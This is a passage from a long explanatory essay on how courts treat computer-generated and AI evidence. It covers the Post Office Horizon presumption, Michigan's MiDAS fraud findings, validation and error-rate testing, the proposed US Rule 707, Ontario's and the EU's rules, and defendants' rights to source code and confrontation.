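Section 69 gave less protection than its wording suggests. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's testimony that a shop's computerized tills were working, although she was not a computer expert. The Post Office could easily have found an employee to say the same about Horizon. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who campaigned for the managers, told Parliament in February 2026 that a Northumberland postmistress had just received a letter overturning her conviction. The Post Office had prosecuted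 her in 1998, while section 69 was still in force.

### Error logs the managers never saw

To rebut the presumption, a manager needed evidence that Horizon could create false shortfalls. Fujitsu recorded faults in the system in a Known Error Log, but managers had no access to it and could see little beyond their own branch's figures. Helpline staff told some of them that nobody else was having problems.

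Seema Misra went on trial in 2010, after the Post Office accused her of stealing about £75,000 from her branch in Surrey. Her expert could suggest ways Horizon might have gone wrong, but didn't have the records to show that any of them had happened at her branch. Before the trial, Fujitsu had identified a fault that affected branch accounts, but the Post Office did not disclose it. The jury convicted Misra, and she went to prison while pregnant. Her lawyers faced the same circular problem as a defendant who must name a flaw in DNA software before seeing its code, but in her case the flaws were already documented.

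A group of 555 managers finally obtained the log by suing the Post Office. In December 2019, Justice Fraser held in *Bates v Post Office* that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that bugs had caused false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts without the manager's knowledge.

The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office* in April 2021. It held that the Post Office, by insisting that Horizon was reliable, had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof". The court upheld three other convictions because Horizon's figures had not been essential to the prosecution's case. In May 2024 Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland without individual review. Ministers accepted that this might clear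 some people who had stolen. The Act did not cover convictions that the Court of Appeal had already upheld.

The presumption made it much easier for the Post Office to get away with withholding evidence that prosecutors already had a duty to disclose. If the Post Office had been required to show that Horizon was reliable before relying on it, defense lawyers would have had a reason to ask about known errors in every case, including those that ended in a guilty plea. The presumption is only partly to blame, though, because a dishonest or careless prosecutor can break any rule of evidence.

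### The call for evidence and what followed

The Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on the presumption in January 2025 and closed it that April. The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, responded that "we should not assume computers are flawless", Computer Weekly reported.

In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to a criminal justice bill that would have brought back section 69. Parallel Parliament's House of Lords transcript, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), records that she withdrew it after the minister, Baroness Levitt, said she was listening but would not promise a solution by the bill's next stage. Another minister, Lord Stockwood, said work was under way to bring the issue to its "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*.

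By March the plan was to use the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts manage criminal cases. This would leave the presumption in place. Baroness Kidron, who had supported the amendment, called the plan a "quick fix" in the March 10 debate (also transcribed by Parallel Parliament). She asked how anyone could contest a computer error without proper access to the system. In September 2026, after the government that had asked for the 2025 responses had left office, the ministry was still promising on its web page to summarize them "in due course".

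Convictions based on Capture, the software that some branches used before Horizon, remain in dispute. Beamish put the number of cases at fewer than 30. The 2024 Act doesn't cover them, and the Post Office opposed the first appeal to reach the Court of Appeal. In June 2026, Flinders reported in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* that an influential group had told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that these convictions were unsafe.

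### From a data mismatch to a seized tax refund

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, a $47 million system, in October 2013. Among other checks, the program compared benefit claims with employers' wage records. Employers reported wages quarterly, but people claimed benefits weekly, so the agency spread each quarter's wages evenly over its 13 weeks.

Suppose a worker earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight. Averaged over all 13 weeks, the wages come to $500 a week, so the worker appears to have been earning throughout the claim. The averaging alone creates this mismatch, even though the records are accurate and the worker is honest.

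MiDAS next sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. According to Midpage's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a summary of a federal appeal, the questionnaire did not explain the facts behind the suspicion. Claimants alleged that the agency posted it only to their online accounts, without sending a letter or an email. If someone didn't reply, or chose certain answers, the program recorded a finding of fraud. For nearly two years it could do this without anyone at the agency looking at the case.

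The agency then stopped any benefits, demanded repayment and added a penalty of four times the supposed overpayment. An overpayment of $3,000 therefore became a debt of $15,000, before interest. To collect, the agency took money from people's wages and intercepted their tax refunds.

Fraud requires intent, and an unanswered questionnaire is almost no evidence of intent. People who have found work have little reason to check an unemployment account. If, say, 80% of dishonest claimants and 70% of honest ones failed to reply, not replying would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 as evidence of fraud.

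In the Michigan Supreme Court case *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Teddy Broe had stopped using his account when his benefits ended, and missed the agency's notices. The agency took his tax refunds in May 2015 and at first rejected his appeal as late. Grant Bauserman promptly contested a demand for $19,910, but the agency still intercepted his tax refund six months later, before reviewing the information he had sent. It eventually withdrew its findings against both men and repaid the money.

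### How often MiDAS was wrong

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS had been wrong 93% of the time. This widely quoted figure comes from the first batch of cases the state reviewed. MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases, and the state had checked 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

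The state later completed its review of fraud determinations. The last two rows of the table, which cover findings that nobody had appealed, come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First batch, 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| All fully automated findings | 40,195 | 85% |
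| Findings an investigator also handled | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency described the first batch as fully automated cases. If they all belong in the second row, the state reversed about 74% of the other cases in that row, so the first batch was not typical. The state reversed about 70% of both kinds of finding combined.

In most of the reversed cases, the agency said, claimants had received too much money but had not intended to defraud anyone. So MiDAS had often identified a real overpayment but wrongly labeled it fraud, which carried the fourfold penalty.

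Some reversals also reflect missing proof. An earlier release, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), covers the first 14,454 reviewed cases that had involved staff. In that group, 72% of the reversals were of findings based on averaged wages. The US Department of Labor had since disallowed averaging, so the agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't. A few of those claimants may well have committed fraud.

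The 44% rate is in some ways more worrying than the 93% rate, because an investigator had handled these cases, often relying on the same averaged wages as the program. Investigators may not have caused the lower rate, since the cases that reached them may already have been stronger.

### The *Bauserman* litigation

MiDAS made fraud findings on its own until August 2015. Bauserman sued the following month, and Broe later joined him. They argued that the agency had taken their property without the notice and hearing that Michigan's constitution requires. The state replied that they had sued too late and could have used other remedies.

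In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the time limit ran from the date the agency took the money, so both men's claims could proceed. In July 2022 it ruled, four to three, that people can seek damages from the state for this kind of violation. The dissenters objected mainly that only the legislature should create a right to damages; they did not defend MiDAS. The majority had to assume the allegations were true, so it made no finding about the system's accuracy. Later that year the state agreed to settle for $20 million.

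Other claimants had less success in federal court, where they sued individual officials and contractors, including SAS, the company behind Houston's teacher scores. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit allowed the due process claim against the officials to proceed, holding that new technology did not excuse them from established duties. But in 2023 it ruled for the remaining supervisors because the claimants had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law (*Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, Justia, 2023).

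### Who should prove that a system works

Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026) quotes two British ministers, from different governments, who defended the presumption in 2024. Both said that almost every case now involves computer evidence and that a change would cause delays. This is a good objection to restoring section 69, which applied to any document a computer produced. Such documents could now include text messages and social media posts, so a prosecutor might have to find someone to vouch for a phone network to prove a message that the defendant admits sending.

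The presumption is also correct about most records, but the records that lead to prosecutions are not a fair sample. Suppose 12,000 branches close their accounts every month, which makes 144,000 accounts a year, and the software gets 99.99% of them right. If every error shows up as a shortfall, about 14 honest managers a year will appear to have lost money. If 30 others steal, nearly a third of the managers with unexplained shortfalls are innocent. A court that presumes the software correct because it is right about most accounts ignores that these cases were selected because the accounts showed shortfalls.

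The burden should fall on whoever can meet it, at least once there is a real dispute. Fujitsu already had a list of known errors and could easily have produced it. A branch manager would have had to reconstruct the same information from outside the system, if that was possible at all.

Several proposals are narrower than section 69. The Ministry of Justice, for example, suggested limiting reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of fraud and plagiarism detectors. This would exempt evidence that a device merely records, such as a photograph or an email, and so most routine records. But the boundary is unclear. The ministry classed breathalyzer readings as recorded, although a breathalyzer calculates its result. A better reason for exempting them is that police can use only government-approved models.

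PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, proposed a similar boundary and a hierarchy running from rule-based systems to complex probabilistic AI. The hierarchy makes sense if it helps a court decide what kind of testing to ask for. It would be a mistake to accept the simple systems without scrutiny, since Horizon and MiDAS would both be among them. The Law Society avoids this problem by asking for regular review and disclosure of technical standards and performance "across the board", and it wants the government to consider similar safeguards in civil cases.

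The most practical proposal, made in 2020 by a group of lawyers and computer scientists including the barrister Paul Marshall, had two stages. A party relying on computer evidence would first disclose records that a well-run organization should already have, such as error logs, records of changes and audits. It would then have to prove that the faults had not affected the evidence, but only if these records raised a real doubt. Undisputed text messages would need no extra work, and Misra's lawyers would have had the error log before her trial. A prosecutor could still hide the log, but doing so would break a specific rule, and a missing log would itself be a reason for doubt. The proposed US Rule 707 would also put the burden on the party offering machine output, but would require that party to show the output was reliable at the outset.

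Michigan needed a simpler check. Before accusing anyone, the agency could have asked the employer which weeks the person had worked. The agency could have got that answer far more easily than someone who had lost their job and didn't know what the accusation was based on.

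## What testing a flag needs before it counts as evidence

Michigan's review of its fraud findings in effect tested MiDAS, but only after the agency had seized people's wages and tax refunds. An agency can test a system before accusing anyone by running it on cases whose true answers the agency already knows and counting the mistakes. Sellers often call a system "validated" after a study or two, but those studies may be weak evidence of how it will perform in a particular case.

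### Three levels of validation

At the first level, researchers show that a method works in principle. At the second, an organization shows that the version it uses works with its own staff, equipment and settings. At the third, someone shows that it works on material like that in the case.

A system can pass at one level and fail at the next. In the Hillary case, STRmix failed at the second level because the laboratory had not run its own tests of the program. In *Johnston*, it failed at the third because the laboratory had not validated it for relatives.

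The first two levels come from a 2016 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists and engineers who advised the White House. It covered methods that compare two samples, such as fingerprints, bullets, bite marks or DNA mixtures, to decide whether they share a source. PCAST said a method had "foundational validity" if studies had shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, with measured error rates. "Validity as applied" meant that the examiner could use the method reliably, had done so in the case and did not overstate the result. For software, validity as applied naturally extends to the version and settings used.

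For methods that depend on human judgment, PCAST wanted "black-box" studies, in which many examiners judge samples and only the researchers know the source. It found that bite-mark comparison was far from valid and that firearms comparison had only one suitable study. Software for analyzing DNA mixtures appeared reliable for mixtures of up to three people, if the person in question had contributed at least 20% of the DNA. The gun in *Anderson* carried a four-person mixture, which was outside that range.

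The FBI objected that PCAST had left out many published studies that met PCAST's own criteria. Attorney General Loretta Lynch said the Justice Department would not adopt the recommendations on admissibility. PCAST asked for the missing studies and reported in January 2017 that it had received none that changed its conclusions. In 2021 the department published a longer rebuttal, arguing that black-box studies are not the only way to establish validity and that an average error rate from such a study does not apply to every examiner and laboratory.

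That last argument is correct, but it supports more testing at the second level. If an average rate doesn't describe a particular laboratory, that laboratory needs to measure its own.

Researchers have since done some of that work. In an explicit response to PCAST, STRmix's developers led a 2018 study that pooled 31 laboratories' tests of the software on 2,825 DNA mixtures from three to six people. Firearms examiners took part in a much larger black-box study than the one PCAST had accepted, but researchers still disagree about how to count the many "inconclusive" answers. The same problem arises with "mixed" verdicts from AI-writing detectors.

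### Fingerprints and long acceptance

American courts have admitted fingerprint comparisons since 1911, and for much of that time examiners described the method as free of error. PCAST found two studies suitable for estimating its false-positive rate. In one, which the FBI helped to run, examiners declared six false matches in 3,628 comparisons of prints from different people, and PCAST calculated that the true rate could be as high as 1 in 306. From the other study, by the Miami-Dade police, PCAST calculated that the rate could be as high as 1 in 18, although some of the errors in that study may have been clerical.

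In June 2026 the New Jersey Supreme Court ordered a hearing on fingerprint evidence. Its ruling means that long acceptance does not validate a method, even one this familiar. New Jersey replaced the Frye standard with a Daubert-style test for criminal cases in 2023, after *Pickett*, so its judges now have to look beyond general acceptance. The order does not establish that fingerprint comparison is unreliable, and PCAST considered the method foundationally valid, provided that jurors heard about the error rates.

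A long record in court doesn't by itself show that software is accurate. Judges have admitted TrueAllele evidence more than fifty times, but rulings that rely on the same studies add no new data. A long record is useful only if someone could have noticed the software's errors. Horizon ran for years in thousands of branches while the Post Office mistook the shortfalls it caused for theft.

### What a usable study reports

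Researchers can measure false positives only if they know which cases are innocent. The auditors of gunshot alerts did not know this. The surest way to know is for researchers to create the cases themselves, for example by mixing DNA from volunteers.

The innocent cases used in testing also have to be realistic, and should usually include those most likely to fool the system. A good study of an AI-writing detector would include essays by second-language students, formulaic lab reports and work that a tutor had legitimately edited. The researchers should choose the threshold for a flag before they see the results, so they can't pick the one that makes the system look best.

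An average can hide a high error rate for one group, so a study should report false positives by group wherever a difference is likely. It also needs enough people in each group. If a test of 300 innocent students includes only 20 who use a screen reader, finding no false positives among those 20 is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 14%.

A vendor's own tests can be sound, but the vendor chooses which cases to use and which results to publish. Outside researchers can check those results only if they can get the software and its license lets them test it and publish what they find. Testers should also report the exact version they used. An update can raise or lower the error rate, so a result for last year's version is only indirect evidence about the current one. To make retesting easier, the vendor can keep a set of cases with known answers and run every new version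 on it.

### Zero errors in 300 cases

Suppose a vendor tests a detector on 300 innocent cases and it flags none of them. The observed false-positive rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. If the true rate is *p*, and errors are independent, the chance of a clean result in *n* cases is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, this is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. So a detector that wrongly flags one innocent person in a hundred would still pass this test about one time in twenty. Statisticians usually treat 5% as the cut-off and say that the test rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. The shortcut is called the rule of three:

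highest plausible false-positive rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of innocent cases tested without an error

A single error in the 300 cases would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The rule also shows how large a test a particular use requires. For a detector with a sensitivity of 90%, as in the earlier cheating example, the table shows how low the false-positive rate must be before a flag alone makes guilt 90% likely. The last column gives the number of innocent cases the detector would have to check without flagging any.

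| Base rate | Highest tolerable false-positive rate | Innocent cases needed, with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 10% | 1.1% | About 270 |
| 50% | 10% | About 30 |

A university that screens every student therefore needs about ten times as much testing as one that runs the detector only on a group in which one student in ten has cheated. Testing that is adequate for that group may be inadequate for screening everyone, even though the software is the same.

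These numbers hold only if the cases are independent. If the 300 essays came from 30 students who wrote ten each, and the detector tends to be right about all of a student's essays or wrong about all of them, the test is closer to one of 30 cases, and the limit is nearer 10% than 1%. The rule also applies only to innocent people like those in the test, so it can't correct for an unrealistic sample.

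The systems in the earlier cases had very different histories of testing.

| System | Who tested it | How | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueAllele | Its inventor co-wrote seven of the eight peer-reviewed studies | Mixtures with known contributors | Little public data for outsiders to assess |
| FST | New York City's medical examiner, which built it | Validation study | Programmers may have changed the code afterward |
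| ShotSpotter | City officials and the ACLU | Compared alerts with the evidence police found | Nobody knows what caused many of the sounds |
| AI-writing detectors | Outside researchers; Turnitin for its own product | Text from before ChatGPT, plus new AI text | Outside tests rarely used ordinary student essays |
| Proctorio | University of Twente | Mock exam with six known cheats | Very small sample |
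| EVAAS | Not the Houston school district, which ran no audit | – | Teachers could not reproduce their scores |
| MiDAS | State of Michigan | Reviewed its own fraud findings | Testing came after the penalties |

### The gap that Rule 707 would fill

An American judge can demand evidence of testing under Federal Rule 702, but that rule covers expert witnesses. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), by the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts the evidence rules, describes how a party might present a program's output without an expert. A witness who merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program might tell the jury its result without knowing how the program works, and Rule 702 would not clearly apply. A party might also offer the output with a certificate of authenticity, but that would not show that the result is correct.

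Similarly, in the state court case *Weeden*, a detective explained a ShotSpotter summary without knowing whether anyone at the company had reviewed the alert.

The committee's proposed Rule 707 covered "machine-generated" evidence that a party offered without an expert and that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. The party would have to meet the requirements Rule 702 sets for an expert. The rule exempted "simple scientific instruments". According to Proskauer, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the rule for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting.

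Of the 59 comments received by the February 2026 deadline, only three supported the rule without reservation, while 27 wanted changes and 27 opposed it. Many complained about its scope, since "machine-generated" could literally cover an email or a fax. Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, who drafts its proposals, expected judges to apply the rule only where a machine imitated human thinking. The plaintiffs' lawyers' association AAJ (2026) doubted that judges would do so consistently. It pointed out that a Google Maps search is very different from a mercury thermometer, which the draft had listed as a simple instrument even though its readings aren't machine-generated.

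The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group, shared the rule's aims but predicted that it would encourage unreliable evidence. Other critics said this could happen if lawyers read the rule as permission to present AI output without an expert. A witness told the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) that it should write standards specifically for machine opinions, because judges would otherwise have to translate rules designed for human experts. The committee answered that the same output would then face different standards depending on whether an expert presented it. That is a good reason to keep the requirements the same, though judges may still need guidance on how to apply them to software.

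### The May 2026 redraft

The committee responded with a longer version. It covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machine-generated evidence and drops the exemption for simple instruments. The party offering AI output must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In "exceptional circumstances" a judge can accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies that show a low error rate. The party must also give its opponent reasonable notice, so the opponent has a fair chance to respond. The rule doesn't cover facts that courts already accept as beyond dispute, such as a driving distance from Google Maps.

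An expert provided to the judge does not necessarily have to testify before the jury. The committee considered a stricter version that would also have required an expert at trial, but members preferred the presumption, which largely addresses the concern that Rule 707 would become an easy way to avoid expert testimony.

An explanatory note to the draft lists questions for the judge, including:

- whether the training data represent the population involved in the case
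- whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, and whether someone can reproduce or audit its output
- whether independent evaluators have tested it and can get access to it
- whether the opponent has enough information about how and why it works

The second question repeats the third level of validation in almost the same words. Under the note, a judge should usually exclude the output of a system whose workings nobody can explain, but the party offering it could overcome this by having an expert describe the system's training and by proving a low error rate. This seems right, since a tribunal can know how often a detector errs without knowing why, although an average error rate may be a poor guide to an unusual case.

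The new definition covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions", which probably includes MiDAS. Its drawback is that it probably excludes accounting programs such as Horizon, which adds up transactions. The committee narrowed the rule to spare routine records from unnecessary hearings, but a branch ledger also looks routine until someone disputes it.

### Whether to wait

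The committee decided in May to study the redraft further and to hear from technical experts and trial lawyers in the fall. Its October 15, 2026 meeting in Boston opened with a panel on deepfakes, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*. Rule 707 is still a draft. The committee had already agreed that the new version would need another round of public comment, and Bloomberg Law calculated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years (*Proposed FRE 707 Stalls*, 2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

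The Justice Department would prefer no rule. Its letter, quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, warned of creating problems "where few problems currently exist". At the May meeting, its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, said that parties were not yet offering AI evidence in court without an expert, and that judges could already require one if they thought it necessary. She also worried about common forensic tools that combine AI with ordinary software. A rule that takes years to write could easily be out of date by the time it takes effect, and a few more years of cases might give the committee better examples.

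The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the May meeting that her colleagues were seeing this too. She gave the example of Cellebrite, a company whose tools copy the contents of phones. A plain copy may need no expert, but if investigators feed it into an AI tool that infers who the owner's key contacts are, the tool is doing an analyst's job. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who has worked with the committee on the rule, considered it untenable that a judge can currently admit such a conclusion through a non-expert, without Rule 702 scrutiny.

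The case for acting is stronger. The lack of reported disputes is weak evidence that there is no problem, because a defense lawyer with no clear rule to invoke may never object, and most defendants plead guilty before anyone could. Rulemaking is also slow, which is a reason to start early. The department's concern about tools that are partly AI is valid, but it calls for a better definition. A party whose tool has good validation studies should have little trouble producing them.

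Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) describes a different solution from Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, who would extend the hearsay rule to exclude statements by AI unless an exception applied. Nothing in the current rules squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, though the officer generally could not repeat the same accusation from a neighbor. Bellin's proposal would fix that, but it might work less well for a system that produces flags automatically every day, since an exception for routine business records could let them in without anyone measuring their error rate. The committee doubted that hearsay was the right model, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

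Even if the courts adopt Rule 707, it won't cover many of the decisions that flags influence. The federal rules of evidence mostly don't apply when a judge issues an arrest warrant or sentences someone, and they don't govern university hearings or workplace investigations. The Kentucky detective who relied on a face match would not have faced a Rule 707 hearing before the arrest.

### Ontario's draft rules

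Ontario is preparing rules for its civil courts, which hear disputes such as claims for wrongful dismissal. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) explains that a judge could require anyone who offers evidence they acknowledge is AI-generated to identify the system, its training data and the inputs and prompts, and to supply evidence that it is valid and reliable. The drafters were particularly concerned about unrepresentative samples and discrimination that Ontario's human rights law prohibits. Under this rule the judge would decide whether to ask for this information, whereas the American draft always puts the burden on the party offering the evidence.

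How the rules treat prompts could matter a great deal in workplaces. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee responsible for the rules, gives the example of asking an AI to compare a worker's productivity with that of colleagues, or to compare the worker's *lack* of productivity. The two prompts would produce materially different results. A validation study of the AI model would not detect this bias unless the researchers had tested the same kind of prompt. A party could keep its prompts confidential, since they may reveal legal strategy, but the judge could then refuse to admit the output.

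Under a second Ontario rule, courts would presume that undisclosed AI-generated material is inadmissible. A judge would first have to find that AI produced the material, and a party may well offer a detector's flag as proof. The detector would then need validation too. Capra told the American committee that even the companies that build AI tools cannot reliably detect AI fabrications, and OpenAI's Shira Anderson said much the same about images at the October meeting.

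The committee revised the rules heavily after consulting lawyers and sent them to the province's attorney general. On November 3, 2026, Wilbur reported that the revised text was due that month.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to test some systems before selling them, whether or not anyone later uses the output in court. Its strictest general duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that monitors students for prohibited behavior during tests, systems that monitor workers' performance or help decide on promotion and dismissal, and police tools that assess the reliability of evidence or the risk that someone will offend.

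Exam proctoring is clearly on this list. A detector that a university runs on take-home essays is harder to place, because nobody monitors the student during the writing and the essay may not be a test. Gunshot detection is also hard to place, because it locates a sound and doesn't directly assess a person or a piece of evidence.

The seller of a high-risk system must use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and must test the system against measures chosen in advance. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. A system that is substantially modified must be assessed again. An employer, university or police force that uses the system must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

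These duties cover most of what a usable study should report, but not independence. For most of the listed systems, the seller carries out the assessment without an outside body. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no maximum false-positive rate, so a system could meet its legal duties and still be too unreliable to prove an accusation. A disciplinary panel could at least use the published figures to estimate how likely a flag is to be wrong.

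A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for these uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. As adopted, the Act also largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers significantly change the design. Existing systems for public authorities must eventually comply, but a private university could keep using an old proctoring program after 2027 without its seller ever having to publish an error rate.

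## What the accused may see and whom they may question

A published error rate describes how a system performs on average. To find out whether a particular flag is wrong, the accused needs to know what data the software received and how it processed that data, and may need to question the people who ran it. Criminal defendants have the strongest rights to do both. Students and employees often have only the rights their institution's rules give them.

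### The disclosure ladder

An accuser can disclose very little or a great deal about a flag. Each further level of disclosure in the table lets the defense test something new.

| What the defense receives | What it can now test |
|---|---|
| Notice that someone used a flag | Whether the case began with software, and so whether there is a flag to contest |
| The score and the threshold | How close the result was, and whether other people scored as high |
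| The input data | Whether the system analyzed the right material, in good enough condition |
| Error studies and change logs | How often the system errs, and whether anyone tested this version |
| Access to run the software | Whether the result survives a change of settings, and how the system treats known innocent cases |
| Source code | Whether the program does what its documentation describes |

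Police have sometimes not even told the accused that a device was used to gather evidence against them. *Law Enforcement Privilege*, by the law professor Rebecca Wexler (2025), describes one example, the Stingray, which tricks nearby phones into revealing information. For more than a decade, American police kept Stingrays secret while relying in court on evidence from them. Some prosecutors dropped cases rather than obey orders to disclose how the devices worked. A defendant who was representing himself exposed the practice after years of research in prison.

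A defendant who knows only that software found a "match" knows very little. The ACLU explained why in a submission on Rule 707 to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules. A police face search returns a list of candidates, sometimes hundreds, with similarity scores. A defendant who can see the list can find out whether they ranked first or eightieth, and ask whether police investigated anyone ranked above them.

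Change logs matter because even a good study may have tested an older version of the program. In the *Pickett* case, the nonprofit Upturn pointed out in support of the defense that the version of TrueAllele in use was newer than every validation study Cybergenetics had cited in its report.

Running the software is often the most informative step, because a validation study can't show how the result for the sample in the case changes with the assumptions entered. For example, an expert can analyze a DNA mixture assuming three contributors, then four, and see whether the likelihood ratio against the defendant falls sharply.

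Source code is most useful when a program departs from its published description, as New York's FST did. In *State v. Chun* (2008), the New Jersey Supreme Court made the manufacturer of a breathalyzer release its code to defense experts. They found a fault that could distort the result when someone gave a third breath sample, and the court required a correction but otherwise accepted the device. Ten years later, the same court's ruling in *State v. Cassidy* opened more than 20,000 breath-test cases to challenge. That case arose from allegations that a police sergeant had skipped a step in calibrating the devices, which nobody could have discovered by reading the code.

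Some courts have ordered extensive disclosure about the tool behind a flag. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court held that a facial recognition program's identity, design and operation, and the database it searched, were relevant to its reliability. The same year, an Illinois appeals court let a defendant seek information from ShotSpotter's maker because a ShotSpotter alert was the only reason police had stopped him.

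### Trade secrets and protective orders

Developers usually resist fuller disclosure by arguing that their software is a trade secret. Some courts recognize a trade-secret privilege, a right to withhold information even if it is relevant evidence. In the 2018 article *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, Wexler argues that criminal courts should not recognize this privilege at all.

Part of her argument is historical, and Pamela Samuelson summarizes it in a review for Jotwell, a website where law professors recommend scholarship. Courts at first recognized no trade secret privilege, because they put finding the truth above a witness's commercial secrets. In the early twentieth century the scholar John Wigmore argued for a privilege in civil suits, and the judge Learned Hand argued against it. Wigmore's side largely won, but no state extended the privilege to criminal cases until California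 did in 1991, and even then the aim was to keep secrets from the public, not from the defendant. The first appellate ruling to use it against a defendant came in 2015, when a California court blocked Martell Chubbs from seeing TrueAllele's source code. According to the ABA Journal's *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice*, courts in New York, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Washington have also refused access to forensic source code on this ground.

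The privilege's recent origin doesn't make it wrong. Wexler's stronger argument is that trade-secret law protects companies mainly from competitors, and someone charged with murder is unlikely to compete with a maker of DNA software.

Developers reply that without secrecy they would have too little reason to develop software that makes trials more accurate. Upturn reports that Mark Perlin told a Washington State court that Cybergenetics had invested millions in TrueAllele and that independent review would be an unacceptable financial risk. Wexler answers that judges can already refuse abusive requests and issue protective orders, and that prizes and government grants could pay for development. The suggestion about grants is speculative. There is better evidence that companies can survive disclosure, since STRmix's makers let defense experts inspect its code under a confidentiality agreement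 and STRmix remains TrueAllele's leading competitor.

Defense experts pose a more realistic risk to trade secrets than defendants do, since an expert might also advise a rival company. Judges manage the same risk in civil suits, where companies routinely produce source code under protective orders, as Upturn notes. It would be odd to give a person facing prison less access to source code than a company suing over a patent.

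A protective order is a sensible compromise if its terms let the expert work, which the terms Cybergenetics first offered in *Pickett* did not. Wexler's 2025 article suggests a way to judge such terms, though it concerns a separate privilege that police claim for methods that criminals could evade if they knew about them. More than 1,100 federal opinions have cited this privilege in forty years. Wexler proposes that judges ask how carefully the police guarded the information before the dispute. If a court order can protect it at least as well, the judge should normally order disclosure.

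The same test would suit trade secrets. A company whose programmers read the code on ordinary laptops can't reasonably insist on video surveillance for a defense expert. But a protective order may prevent an expert who finds a fault in one case from telling the next defendant. The expert in *Anderson* had already seen TrueAllele's code but could not tell the next defendant about it.

### The Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act

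Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, has tried to abolish the privilege in federal criminal cases by statute. He introduced the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act in 2019 and 2021. In February 2024 he reintroduced it with Dwight Evans of Pennsylvania, according to his office's *Black Box Algorithms’ Use in Criminal Justice System Tackled by Bill* (2024). The 2024 bill went to two House committees and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

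The *Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act of 2024*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would have given defendants nearly full access to forensic software: a working copy of the program, its source code, earlier versions, the relevant data and a record of bugs and fixes. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would have tested forensic software and published the results. Evidence from a program would have been inadmissible unless the developer had submitted the program for testing and agreed not to sue the defense for analyzing it.

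That last rule covered evidence "in any criminal case", with no exception for evidence that helps the defense. Public defenders who used TrueAllele to argue for a client's innocence, as some did in Washington, D.C., could have lost that evidence because the company had not submitted its software. The bill also defined forensic software broadly enough to include a spreadsheet that an analyst used to interpret evidence. Congress could end the privilege without adopting either of these provisions.

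### From *Crawford* to *Smith v. Arizona*

A defendant can't question documents or software about what someone did in the laboratory on the day of a test. Since *Crawford*, a criminal defendant has had the right to confront whoever makes a testimonial statement, and the Supreme Court has gradually applied this right to forensic reports.

In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors proved that a substance was cocaine by submitting sworn certificates from analysts who did not testify. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the certificates were testimonial because the analysts had prepared them for use at trial. Massachusetts argued that neutral scientific testing did not require cross-examination of the analysts. Justice Scalia answered for the majority that cross-examination could expose a dishonest or incompetent analyst.

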